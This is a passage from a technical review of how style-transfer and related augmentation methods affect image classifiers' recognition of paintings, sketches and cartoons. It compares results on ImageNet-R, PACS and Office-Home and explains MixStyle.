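Stylized training had no clear advantage over AugMix or DeepAugment. AugMix was 0.4 points worse on renditions but 1.8 points better on photographs, and DeepAugment was better on both. The small differences on renditions may be due to chance, since repeating the same training gives somewhat different results. The difference on photographs is more informative, because both art-free methods lowered the error there while stylized training raised it.

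DeepAugment trains on two altered copies of each photograph, while the SIN recipe uses one. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested each set of copies separately, which makes the comparison fairer. The error on ImageNet-R was 58.5% with only the copies from the compression network, the same as with stylized training, and 60.3% with only the copies from the enlarging network. Neither set raised the error on photographs.

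Another variant, Noise2Net, distorts images with an untrained network whose design and weights are random. That network contains no information about paintings or photographs, yet training with Noise2Net reached 57.6%. The brushwork and palettes in SIN therefore seem to add little beyond what random distortion provides. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that texture bias harms recognition of renditions, because the methods that helped distort texture. That interpretation fits those methods, but ResNet-152, a larger version of the standard network, reached 58.7% after training on plain photographs. It gained about as much as the stylized network without any distorted texture.

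The gains from AugMix and DeepAugment also nearly add up. Alone they lowered the error on renditions by 5.0 and 6.1 points, and together by 10.7, so they must correct largely different mistakes. Using both also lowered the error of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 47.9% on renditions and from 6.2% to 6.1% on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues did not combine stylized photographs with either method, so their results don't show whether stylization would lower the error further.

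### Why a smaller gap can mean a worse classifier

Researchers often judge robustness by the gap between the two errors. By that measure, adversarial training is the best method in the table, with a gap of 43.5 points compared with 56.0 for the standard network. This method trains a network on photographs whose pixels have been changed slightly to fool it as much as possible. Here each colour value could change by at most 4 steps out of 255.

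But the adversarially trained network's error rose by 4.7 points on renditions and by 17.2 points on photographs, so the gap between them shrank by 12.5 points. A classifier that guessed at random among the 200 classes would have no gap, because it would be wrong 99.5% of the time on both.

The same effect makes stylized training look slightly better than it is. Its gap is 6.4 points smaller than the standard network's, but 1.0 of those points comes from doing worse on photographs. AugMix reduced the error on renditions by 5.0 points, but its gap shrank by only 4.2 because it also improved on photographs. The gap is a fair summary only when the error on photographs stays roughly the same, so it is safer to read the two errors separately.

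### The gain on renditions beside the jump on stylized photographs

The results for synthetic and real images in the two original papers are not directly comparable. Training on SIN alone raised top-5 accuracy on stylized photographs from 16.4% to 79.0%, over 1,000 classes. Training on both SIN and photographs reduced top-1 error on ImageNet-R by 5.4 points, over 200 classes.

In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 about ten times with each of several methods and measured top-1 accuracy on the same test sets. The figures below are averages.

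| Training | Photographs | Stylized photographs (SIN) | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 73.8% | 7.9% | 22.8% |
| SIN only | 55.9% | 53.2% | 25.0% |
| Stylized photographs with mixed labels | 74.4% | 16.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepAugment, compression network | 73.7% | 12.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepAugment, enlarging network | 72.8% | 11.0% | 26.5% |

Training on SIN alone raised accuracy by 45.3 points on stylized photographs but only 2.2 points on real renditions, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 17.9 points. With these changes, overall accuracy would improve only if nearly nine in ten images were renditions. The comparison somewhat favors the stylized test, since the same algorithm made its images and the training images. But a researcher who looked only at that test would have greatly overestimated how well the network recognizes art.

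The method in the "mixed labels" row also uses style transfer, but it takes its styles from other ImageNet photographs. A picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture is labeled partly cat and partly elephant, so the network learns to use both cues. This network scored only 16.1% on SIN, far below the SIN-trained network, but it did better on real renditions and lost no accuracy on photographs. Scores on stylized photographs would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order for art.

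Kalischek and colleagues' standard network recognized 22.8% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, far fewer than the 36.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues' recognized. It is also about two points weaker on photographs, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. One possible reason is that a network choosing among 200 classes will be right more often than one choosing among 1,000. The gains from augmentation are much more similar across the two studies. DeepAugment with the compression network gained 5.4 points in the first study and 5.0 in the second, and with the enlarging network 3.6 and 3.7. The difference between the 5.4-point gain for mixed training and the 2.2-point gain for SIN alone is therefore probably real, which suggests that a network needs to train on ordinary photographs even when the goal is to recognize art.

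Kalischek and colleagues themselves draw a more sceptical conclusion. They ranked the methods on each test set and ran a statistical test on the average ranks, which showed that no method significantly outperformed plain training on images that truly differ from the training data. This does not cancel the gains on ImageNet-R, where accuracy varied by only about 0.3 to 0.5 points across repeated runs for most methods, because the test compared methods across a whole range of image types, including ImageNet-R. They also note that their result does not prove the methods are equal, since more test sets might reveal a difference.

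The warning about single runs is harder to dismiss, because accuracy on unfamiliar images fluctuated even between neighbouring stages of the same training run. With plain training, accuracy on edge drawings was 32.6% at its best stage but 22.6% at the stage that scored best on photographs. A researcher who picks the stage using the test results can therefore report a gain that would not appear in actual use.

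A broader comparison also suggests that stylized photographs are a poor substitute for art. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and checked whether those that ranked high on one test also ranked high on others. The rankings agreed to a notable degree across most tests, but not on SIN or on images altered to fool each network. SIN is still useful for testing how a network handles scrambled texture, but a high score on it is little reason to expect a high score on renditions.

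### Line drawings and other types of rendition

Hendrycks and colleagues give one error rate for the whole of ImageNet-R, so their results can't show whether stylized training helps more on paintings than on, say, embroidery. Other tests give part of the answer. Kalischek and colleagues also tested their networks on sketches, on edge drawings made from photographs, and on black silhouettes:

| Training | Sketches | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
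|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 56.0% | 22.6% | 47.3% |
| SIN only | 70.2% | 58.4% | 46.9% |

Here the SIN-trained network did very well on pictures made of lines but gained nothing on silhouettes. If it had simply learned to recognize shapes, it should have improved on silhouettes too, since they contain only an outer contour. Perhaps SIN training makes a network better at using inner lines, such as the edge of a wing or the rim of an eye, which silhouettes lack and stylization often keeps. That would fit the earlier finding that networks with small patches still do fairly well on SIN. These scores come from a different set of tests with its own classes, so they can't be compared directly with accuracies on ImageNet-R.

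For ImageNet-Sketch, with all 1,000 classes, there is a result for the older network AlexNet. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Random Convolutions, 2020) compares the SIN-trained version with one trained on photographs that have passed through small filters with random weights. Such filters change colours and fine texture and leave the larger shapes in place. The top-1 accuracies were:

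- 12.0% for the AlexNet that Wang and colleagues trained on photographs, and 10.3% for a second, weaker one
- 17.6% after training on SIN
- 18.1% after training with random filters

SIN training added 5.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the baseline, which is similar to the gain on ImageNet-R. Random filters use no art, but like Noise2Net they improved accuracy almost as much as SIN training, which uses the styles of paintings. The SIN version also had the advantage of starting from a network already trained on photographs. Its top-5 accuracy was slightly higher, at 36.2% against 35.4% for random filters. All these networks still misclassify more than four in five drawings.

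### Training on generated renditions

Style transfer can only repaint an existing photograph, whereas newer image generators can produce a painted or sketched object from a caption, with a pose and outline that need not match any photograph. In principle, this removes one of the main limits of stylized training.

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, tested the idea with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large and varied collection of captioned images. They put the name of each ImageNet class into 80 caption templates, some for photographs and others for sketches or renditions, and generated 1.3 million images, as many as in ImageNet's training set. They then trained a ResNeXt-50 on the real and generated images together.

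Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 56.2% on ImageNet-R and from 25.0% to 40.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. It stayed at 78.4% on the original ImageNet test photographs but fell from 68.5% to 66.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Gaining 14 points on renditions while losing at most 2 on photographs is still a better trade-off than Hendrycks and colleagues got from stylized training. The networks and training recipes differ, so the two gains can't be subtracted from each other.

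Bansal and Grover did not test style transfer, but they tested DeepAugment, and this links the two sets of experiments. They used 100 ImageNet classes and 130,000 photographs, added an equal number of altered or generated images, and averaged the results over three networks.

| Added to the photographs | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 28.4% | 49.8% |
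| DeepAugment | 86.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% |
| Images from a generator trained only on ImageNet | 86.7% | 27.9% | 55.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a …" | 87.4% | 35.7% | 59.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a …" | 87.4% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, all 80 templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% |

Images generated from captions that asked for renditions beat those from captions that asked for photographs by 8.3 points on ImageNet-R and 10.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. This is good evidence that the images' artistic content matters. But DeepAugment, which uses no art, came within a point of the rendition captions on ImageNet-R and within 1.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Only the full mixture of captions clearly beat it. The gains are much larger here than in the experiments on all of ImageNet, perhaps because a network trained on only 130,000 photographs benefits more from any added variety.

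Even images generated from "photo" captions added 9.7 points on ImageNet-R. Bansal and Grover take this as a sign that generated images can make a classifier more robust without being designed to match the test images. The gain may also mean that Stable Diffusion's "photos" don't look entirely like photographs, or that they show objects in more settings than ImageNet does.

The generator's training data makes a large difference. A generator trained only on ImageNet photographs added 5.2 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on sketches. Bansal and Grover also trained Stable Diffusion further on ImageNet, to make its output look more like the real photographs, and repeated the experiment on all 1,000 classes. The benefit on ImageNet-R disappeared, with accuracy at 41.5%, slightly below the 42.2% of the network trained on photographs alone. So the classifier's gain from generated renditions depends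 on the generator having learned from real pictures how people draw and paint. The method transfers knowledge of art from one training set to another, whereas style transfer tries to use only knowledge of texture.

Real photographs are still necessary. A ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images scored 32.4% on photographs and 37.4% on ImageNet-R, worse than the standard network on both. However, its effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 45.3 points, far above the mixture's 16.7. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the unfamiliar images minus the accuracy expected of ordinary networks with the same score on photographs. It is meant to be fairer than the simple gap, but it also rewards a poor score on photographs, because a low score there reduces the expected accuracy that is subtracted.

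### ImageNet-R and models trained on web images

In 2020, a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images classified 75.8% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 42.5% without that pretraining, but Hendrycks and colleagues cautioned that Instagram is full of renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports that caution with experiments on CLIP, a model that learns to match web images with their captions. Versions trained only on natural images did far worse on renditions than versions whose training data included them, although both held up equally well on unusual photographs. A high ImageNet-R score from a web-trained model of 2025 or 2026 therefore partly reflects how much art it has trained on, and isn't comparable to the 41.5% that stylized training reached from photographs.

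## Stylized training images tested on unseen paintings, cartoons and sketches

Experiments on PACS avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers control which kinds of picture the network trains on. In *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) tested whether a small share of stylized images helps and whether the styles have to come from art. They used the leave-one-domain-out protocol and a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

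During training, their program replaced each image with a stylized version with a probability of 10%, using AdaIN at full strength. The network therefore saw about nine unaltered images for every repainted one, whereas SIN repaints everything. They tried three sources of style:

- **Outside paintings.** Styles came from Painter by Numbers, the collection that also supplied the styles for SIN.
- **Other training domains.** A photograph might take on the colours and lines of a cartoon.
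- **Same domain.** A photograph could borrow only from another photograph, and a cartoon only from another cartoon.

The table gives top-1 accuracy for a ResNet-18 on each unseen domain, averaged over three runs.

| Source of styles | Art paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside paintings | 84.60% | 78.81% | 78.90% | 96.29% |
| Other training domains | 83.17% | 78.90% | 79.87% | 96.27% |
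| Same domain | 80.81% | 78.85% | 77.83% | 96.45% |

Taking styles from outside paintings gave the highest score on art paintings, and taking them from the other training domains gave the highest score on sketches. Both leads are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The lead was 1.4 points on art paintings, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6 for the two scores, and 1.0 point on sketches, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. Taking styles from within the same domain scored at least 2.4 points lower than the other two sources on art paintings. The style source made no difference on cartoons.

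Somavarapu and colleagues also report scores up to about 2 points higher, which they got by picking the stage of training that did best on the test domain. The table leaves these out because this choice requires labels from the test domain, which are not available in real use. Anyone with enough labelled paintings to make this choice could have trained on them.

### The gain over ordinary training

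These scores don't show how much stylization added, and Somavarapu and colleagues report baselines without it only for sketches. ResNet-18 scored 65.66% on sketches with no augmentation. The usual random changes (mirroring, cropping, and shifts of colour and brightness) raised that to 71.91%, and adding painting styles raised it to 78.90%. Stylization added 7.0 points, compared with 6.3 from the usual changes.

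The best evidence for the other domains comes from *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi, 2021), which compares the same ResNet-18 design trained with and without stylized images. The paper also uses Office-Home, which has 15,500 images of 65 everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Each image could take its style from any other image in the same batch (the small group of images that a network processes together), so the training used no outside art. Each row below shows accuracy on one unseen domain.

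| Unseen domain | Ordinary training | With stylized images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS art paintings | 77.28% | 82.73% | +5.45 |
| PACS cartoons | 73.89% | 77.97% | +4.08 |
| PACS sketches | 67.01% | 81.61% | +14.60 |
| PACS photos | 95.83% | 94.95% | −0.88 |
| Office-Home art | 57.14% | 58.71% | +1.57 |
| Office-Home clip art | 46.96% | 52.33% | +5.37 |
| Office-Home product pictures | 73.50% | 72.95% | −0.55 |
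| Office-Home real-world photographs | 75.72% | 75.00% | −0.72 |

The gain was 5.45 points on PACS art paintings but only 1.57 on Office-Home art. It was far larger on sketches than on any other domain.

The sketch gain here is about twice what Somavarapu and colleagues found, probably because the baselines differ. Cappio Borlino and colleagues compared stylization with a network trained only on mirrored and cropped images, without colour changes. Measured against no augmentation, the gain of Somavarapu and colleagues would be 13.2 points, close to the 14.6 in the table. Simple colour changes can therefore provide some of the gain that stylization gives on sketches, and the same may be true of the 5.45 points on paintings.

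### Stylization compared with more elaborate training methods

Many researchers who work on PACS use more complicated training methods, and Cappio Borlino and colleagues tested four of them on ResNet-18. Three change how the network learns. For example, one simulates exposure to unfamiliar domains during training, and another also trains the network to tell which way up a picture is. The fourth trains a second network to alter the images so that their domain is hard to recognize. Without stylized images, all four beat ordinary training, with average PACS accuracies between 79.68% and 81.83% against 78.50%. Adding stylized images improved all four methods, but ordinary training then did better, reaching 84.32% against their 82.15% to 83.75%.

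Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, had already cast doubt on such methods without using stylized images. They fixed the weights of AlexNet's last layer, which turns features into class scores, at random values and trained only the earlier layers, following the usual PACS protocol.

| Network | Art paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photos | Average |
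|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet | 61.18% | 65.70% | 55.95% | 88.14% | 67.74% |
| AlexNet with a random last layer | 60.25% | 68.38% | 63.01% | 88.27% | 70.00% |

This crude change matched one of the two elaborate methods they compared it with (70.01%) and came within 2.6 points of the other (72.62%). But it didn't help with art paintings, and every network they tested remained far worse on art than on photos. Boulton and Hall conclude that better ways of separating classes can't solve the cross-depiction problem while the underlying features mainly describe texture. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, since they never changed the features by other means, but the stylization results fit their view fairly well. In the experiments of Cappio Borlino and colleagues, stylized images raised AlexNet's average from 71.80% to 77.31%, a gain of 5.5 points, compared with 2.3 from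 the random layer.

### Whether the styles have to come from art

The small differences between the first two rows of the opening table suggest that the source of the styles matters little. Somavarapu and colleagues also found little difference on Office-Home, where the average score was 64.45% with styles from outside paintings, 64.42% with styles from the other training domains and 64.31% with styles from the same domain. On Office-Home's art domain alone, the three scores were within 0.6 points of each other.

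Another experiment restricted which training domains could supply styles. When art paintings were the unseen domain, every combination of style sources that included photographs scored between 82.3% and 83.3%, and every combination without them scored between 78.2% and 79.8%. Photographs alone gave 83.32%, as good as all three domains together. So training on images in the styles of photographs can improve a network's recognition of objects in paintings. When sketches were the unseen domain, combinations that included cartoons scored between 79.6% and 80.7%, and those without them scored between 74.0% and 75.4%.

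A likely explanation is that styles help most when they resemble those of the test domain. Photographs and paintings both tend to have shading and many colours, while cartoons and sketches share flat areas and strong lines. If so, the results for outside paintings need some caution. Many pictures in Painter by Numbers may look much like the art paintings in PACS, so the network may have trained on styles close to those of the supposedly unseen domain. Somavarapu and colleagues did not check how similar the two collections are. Such similarity can't explain much of the gain, because styles from the other training domains came within 1.4 points on the same test, but the 84.60% is the least strict of their three results for paintings.

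Paintings have had a clearer advantage on another task. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* covers networks that learn from video-game images to label every pixel of real street scenes. Styles from 10,000 paintings worked better than styles from other game images, which came fairly close, and better than styles from the street photograph collections used for the test. Resemblance to the test images can't explain this result, since street photographs look more like them than paintings do. Paintings may have helped more here than on PACS because images from one game look rather alike, so paintings add variety that the training set lacks, while PACS already has three contrasting domains to borrow styles from. The kind of painting mattered little. Pools of 10,000 paintings with simple, medium or complex textures gave scores of 32.1, 32.2 and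 32.2 on a 100-point measure of how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

### What PACS leaves out about photographs

The photo column of a PACS table measures how well a network recognizes photographs after earlier training on ImageNet and then training on art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The 96% in that column is therefore not clean accuracy. To measure how much stylization reduces accuracy for someone who already classifies photographs, researchers would have to train on photographs, with and without stylized versions, and test on new photographs of the same kind. Somavarapu and colleagues held back some images from their training domains to choose settings, but their results tables list accuracy only on unseen domains.

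Their results suggest that the share of stylized images matters. When they raised the probability of stylizing an image from 25% to 100%, average accuracy on PACS fell from 84.34% to 81.25%, with drops of 1.4 points on unseen photos and 5.4 on cartoons. As with SIN, the network needed some unaltered images to do well even on art. But Cappio Borlino and colleagues stylized 90% of their PACS images and reached much the same average as Somavarapu and colleagues did with 10%, so no single share is best for every set-up.

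### Shape accuracy and texture accuracy

Somavarapu and colleagues also tested how the stylized images affected the network's reliance on shape over texture. They made cue-conflict images by giving PACS sketches the textures of other objects, using only sketches and textures that every network they compared classified correctly. Adding painting styles to the usual augmentation raised shape bias from 8.6% to 29.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the 81% for SIN because they were averaged across classes and measured on sketches rather than photographs.

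Shape bias measures whether a network classifies by shape or texture when the two disagree. To see which cues the network could still detect, researchers froze it, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to name the shape in each cue-conflict image. The new layer's accuracy is called shape accuracy. They measured texture accuracy the same way, training the new layer to name the texture instead.

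| Network | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.35% | 63.81% |
| No augmentation | 46.99% | 100.00% |
| Usual augmentation | 52.70% | 99.36% |
| Usual augmentation and painting styles | 59.05% | 99.05% |

Adding painting styles raised shape accuracy by 6.4 points and barely changed texture accuracy. Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on objects in many textures still encodes texture, but that its original last layer has learned not to use it. Even a network with random weights identified 63.8% of the textures, so texture information seems hard to lose.

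The set had at most 45 images per class, or 315 in all, so the gain in shape accuracy amounts to about 20 images. Across the three trained networks, accuracy on PACS sketches rose with shape accuracy, which the researchers take as support for their explanation. However, three networks are too few to separate the effect of shape from the effects of other things that stylization changes.

### Random style vectors and styles from the same batch

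Other methods also repaint the training images but get their styles differently. In *Style Augmentation* (2018), Jackson and colleagues used a style-transfer network that describes any style by a list of 100 numbers. They computed these lists for the paintings in Painter by Numbers, then calculated the average list and how the numbers vary together. During training, they drew new lists at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the same average and variation, so they no longer needed the paintings, and the resulting styles need not match any existing one. A strength setting mixed each random list with the list for the photograph's own style. On a small collection of labelled photographs, half strength worked best, with two unaltered images for every stylized one.

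Jackson and colleagues tested random styles on Office, a dataset older than Office-Home that shows 31 kinds of office object in shop pictures, photographs from a good camera and webcam images. They trained networks on two of these image types and tested them on the third. With one network, InceptionV3, random styles beat random colour changes by 3.0 to 4.3 points. Random styles alone beat a mix of seven standard augmentations in only 4 of 12 comparisons across four networks, but using both was best in all 12. This agrees with the sketch results on PACS, where stylization improved a network that already had the usual augmentation.

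None of these tests involved art, although the styles came from paintings. Jackson and colleagues also state, without giving a figure, that their method lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. They explain that texture is such a good clue to the class there that scrambling it removes useful information.

In *StyleAugment*, Chun and Park (2021) criticized Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) because paintings differ so much from photographs that the stylized images often lose their content, and because each photograph gets only one style. Their method uses AdaIN to give every photograph in a batch the style of another photograph from the same batch, then trains on both versions. A photograph gets a different style the next time it is used. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% for ResNet-18 and from 76.1% to 73.8% for ResNet-50, though accuracy on corrupted photographs rose.

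So taking styles from photographs still lowers accuracy on clean photographs. The comparison is a little unfair to StyleAugment, because the standard networks had trained with colour changes and those trained on restyled images had not. Chun and Park think this explains part of the loss, and they also blame the quality of AdaIN's pictures. On a smaller task, with nine broad classes and about 54,600 training photographs, StyleAugment raised clean accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%, while a network trained on SIN scored 88.4%. Replacing AdaIN with a method that keeps edges intact and transfers mainly colour and light raised it to 94.1%. Chun and Park did not test on renditions.

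In *Data Augmentation Through Random Style Replacement*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace only random regions of a training image with the matching patches from its stylized version. They report better accuracy and faster training than with earlier style augmentation.

### Training on photographs alone

The PACS results so far come from networks trained on other kinds of art. In *Artistic Object Recognition by Unsupervised Style Adaptation*, Thomas and Kovashka (2018) instead trained an AlexNet with labels only for photographs and tested it on PACS paintings, cartoons and sketches.

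The method used unlabelled images from the test domain. The first version sorted these images into ten groups by their Gram matrices, trained a separate style-transfer network on the most typical image from each group, and repainted every photograph in all ten styles. The second version used AdaIN, with ten random images from the test domain as styles for each photograph. In both versions, the classifier trained on original and repainted photographs together, with a penalty that pushed it towards features that don't distinguish the two.

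| Training | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 56.0% | 27.6% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| With photographs in ten typical styles | 62.4% | 48.5% | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| With photographs restyled by AdaIN | 61.9% | 48.0% | 68.9% | 59.6% |
| Best rival method, without style transfer | 61.4% | 66.8% | 41.7% | 56.6% |
| Labelled images of the test domain | 86.3% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

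The first row shows how much accuracy under the standard protocol depends on having drawings in the training set. The AlexNet baseline of Li and colleagues, which also trained on the other artistic domains, scored 63.1% on cartoons, while the photo-only network scored 27.6%. On paintings the difference was only about seven points. The two set-ups differ in detail, but the 35-point gap on cartoons is too large for those differences to explain.

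Training on stylized photographs raised accuracy by about 6 points on paintings, 21 on cartoons and 33 to 36 on sketches. The gain on paintings is close to the 5.45 points that Cappio Borlino and colleagues found under the easier protocol. It closes only about a fifth of the gap to a network trained on labelled paintings, which suggests that these styles don't address most of what makes objects in paintings hard to recognize.

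Repainting accounts for only part of the gain. Thomas and Kovashka assembled a second collection, covering ten kinds of animal, and removing the penalty lowered accuracy on its cartoons from 38.4% to 29.9%. Accuracy on PACS sketches was also higher with ten typical styles (65.3%) than with ten random ones (56.9%). Picking typical styles requires access to all the unlabelled test images, not just the ten the method finally uses.

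This is why the result counts as domain adaptation, which prepares a network for a known target, rather than domain generalization. An archive could use the method as it stands to sort its unlabelled woodcuts. But the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a kind of art not seen in advance. Thomas and Kovashka's main comparison doesn't include styles from unrelated paintings, which would have shown how much seeing the target art beforehand helped. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) follows a stricter protocol, now common in work on learning from a single domain, in which the network trains only on PACS photos and is tested on the other three domains without seeing any of their images beforehand.

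Stylized training was weak on cartoons, where the rival method in the table beat both stylized versions by 18 points. The rival also trains on the unlabelled artworks, but it learns directly from the cartoons instead of copying their colours and textures onto photographs. On sketches, it lost to both stylized versions by at least 23 points. Thomas and Kovashka acknowledge that their method can't handle the large, exaggerated changes of shape in some cartoons and sketches.

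## Mixing styles inside the network

Most of the methods so far make a restyled picture and then train a classifier on it. But AdaIN changes the style before its decoder produces a picture, and *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) leaves the decoder out. Its module, MixStyle, sits between the layers of the classifier and blends the channel statistics of two training images. The classifier therefore trains on features in new styles without the corresponding pictures being generated. The module takes only a few lines of code.

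### The steps of MixStyle

During training, a network processes images in batches. For each batch, MixStyle does the following:

1. It shuffles a copy of the batch, so that every image gets a partner.
2. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of every channel, separately for each image.
3. It draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each image.
4. It blends the image's statistics with those of its partner.
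5. It normalizes the image's own activations and gives them the blended statistics.

If $x$ stands for a channel's activations on the image and $\tilde{x}$ for the same channel's activations on the partner, the blended spread and mean are

$$\gamma_{mix} = \lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\tilde{x}), \qquad \beta_{mix} = \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(\tilde{x})$$

and the output is

$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x) = \gamma_{mix}\left(\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \beta_{mix}$$

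In the AdaIN example, the image's channel had activations of 1 and 3, so its mean was 2 and its spread was 1, while the other picture had a mean of 5 and a spread of 2. With a weight of 0.75 on the image's own statistics, the blended spread is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 and the blended mean is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.75. The normalized activations are −1 and 1, and multiplying them by the blended spread and adding the blended mean gives 1.5 and 4.0. The image keeps its label, so a photographed dog with some of a cartoon's statistics is still labeled a dog.

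With a weight of 0.5, the output would be 2 and 5, the same as AdaIN at half strength. Blending the statistics gives the same result as blending the activations, so at a single layer MixStyle is AdaIN with a random strength. But it works on the classifier's own features, which pass directly to the next layer.

Zhou and colleagues draw the weight from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.1, so about 81% of the weights fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. Most images therefore keep nearly all of their own statistics or take nearly all of their partner's. Always taking the partner's statistics in full gave 82.1% on PACS, compared with 82.8% for the random weights. The standard deviations were 0.5 and 0.4, so the blending itself added little that they could measure.

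The module acts on the features with a probability of 0.5 on each training pass. It is off at test time, so the finished classifier is as large and as fast as an ordinary one. A network learns by tracing its errors back through each calculation. Zhou and colleagues block this tracing at the means and spreads because training could otherwise undo the effect of the mixing.

If the training images have domain labels, half of the batch comes from one domain and half from another, and each image gets a partner from the other half. A photograph might take its statistics from a sketch, for example. Without domain labels, the module pairs images at random.

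### Early and late layers

On PACS, the module follows the first three of ResNet-18's four residual blocks, which are groups of layers. Zhou and colleagues plotted the statistics after each block for images from all four PACS domains. The images clustered by domain, such as sketch or photo, after the first three blocks and by object class after the fourth.

Moving the module around had the effect that this would predict. The scores are average accuracy on PACS, with random partners:

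| Blocks followed by MixStyle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| First | 80.1% |
| First and second | 81.6% |
| Second and third | 81.7% |
| First, second and third | 82.8% |
| First and fourth | 76.3% |
| All four | 75.6% |

Adding the fourth block lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, to well below that of the plain network. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the next layer, which reduces each channel to its average. The last layer names the object from those averages alone, so if the module has replaced a channel's mean with the partner's, the last layer receives nothing from the original channel. With a weight of 0, a dog paired with a guitar would have exactly the guitar's features but the label "dog". Since the module acts half the time and about 41% of the weights are below 0.1, roughly one image in five would have features that are more than nine tenths its partner's.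 This does no harm when the partner belongs to the same class, but most partners don't.

How deep into the network MixStyle should be applied depends on the task. For matching photographs of pedestrians from different cameras, two blocks worked better than three. Anyone who applies MixStyle to a new collection therefore has to choose the depth again or use a value found on other data.

### Results on PACS

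Zhou and colleagues compared MixStyle with ordinary training and with Mixup. Mixup is a common augmentation that averages the pixels of two images and also their labels, so the target might be 70% dog and 30% guitar. Manifold Mixup does the same with features inside the network. All rows use a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and each column shows accuracy on one unseen domain.

| Training | Art paintings | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
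|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.0% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| Mixup | 76.8% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 66.6% | 78.5% |
| Manifold Mixup | 75.6% | 70.1% | 93.5% | 65.4% | 76.2% |
| MixStyle, random partners | 82.3% | 79.0% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 82.8% |
| MixStyle, partners from another domain | 84.1% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% |

When MixStyle paired images at random, it raised accuracy by 5.3 points on paintings, 3.1 on cartoons and 4.6 on sketches. Pairing images from different domains increased the gains on paintings and sketches to 7.1 and 6.7 points. Accuracy on photos hardly changed, because the plain network already classified 96% of them correctly, leaving little room for improvement.

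Neither form of Mixup helped. Both blend the objects as well as the styles, producing images unlike those in a collection of paintings, such as a half-transparent guitar over a dog. Zhou and colleagues also tried blending the pixels while keeping a single label, which gave 77.3%. So mixing in general does not explain the gain, and it seems to matter that only the statistics are mixed. *FIXED* (2022) also reports that plain Mixup did worse than ordinary training on some benchmarks, and attributes this to the mixing of domain information.

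Cappio Borlino and colleagues also used ResNet-18 but stylized the images themselves. Compared with their results, MixStyle looks about as good on paintings and cartoons but clearly weaker on sketches. Stylized images gave 82.73% on paintings and 81.61% on sketches, while MixStyle's best sketch score is 75.9%. The plain networks in the two experiments scored within about two points of each other on those domains, which is too close to explain the difference on sketches.

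Zhou and colleagues also restricted each batch to one domain, so that photographs, for example, could mix only with other photographs. Average accuracy was then 80.4%, a gain of 0.9 points, compared with a gain of 3.3 points when partners were chosen at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from mixing styles across domains. An archive with labelled photographs but no labelled art could mix only within one domain, so its gain would probably be closer to 0.9 points.

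To check whether MixStyle reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of images, they tested it on held-out pictures from the training domains. Accuracy was 99.50% with ordinary training and 99.56% with MixStyle. The test could hardly have revealed a loss, since there were only seven classes and accuracy was already close to 100%.

### Office-Home, scarce labels and unlabelled paintings

Office-Home, with 65 classes, is harder. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the paper, reports results on it with the module placed after only the first two blocks.

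| Unseen domain | Ordinary training | Random partners | Partners from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 58.9% | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| Clip art | 49.4% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| Product pictures | 74.3% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Real-world photographs | 76.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| Average | 64.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% |

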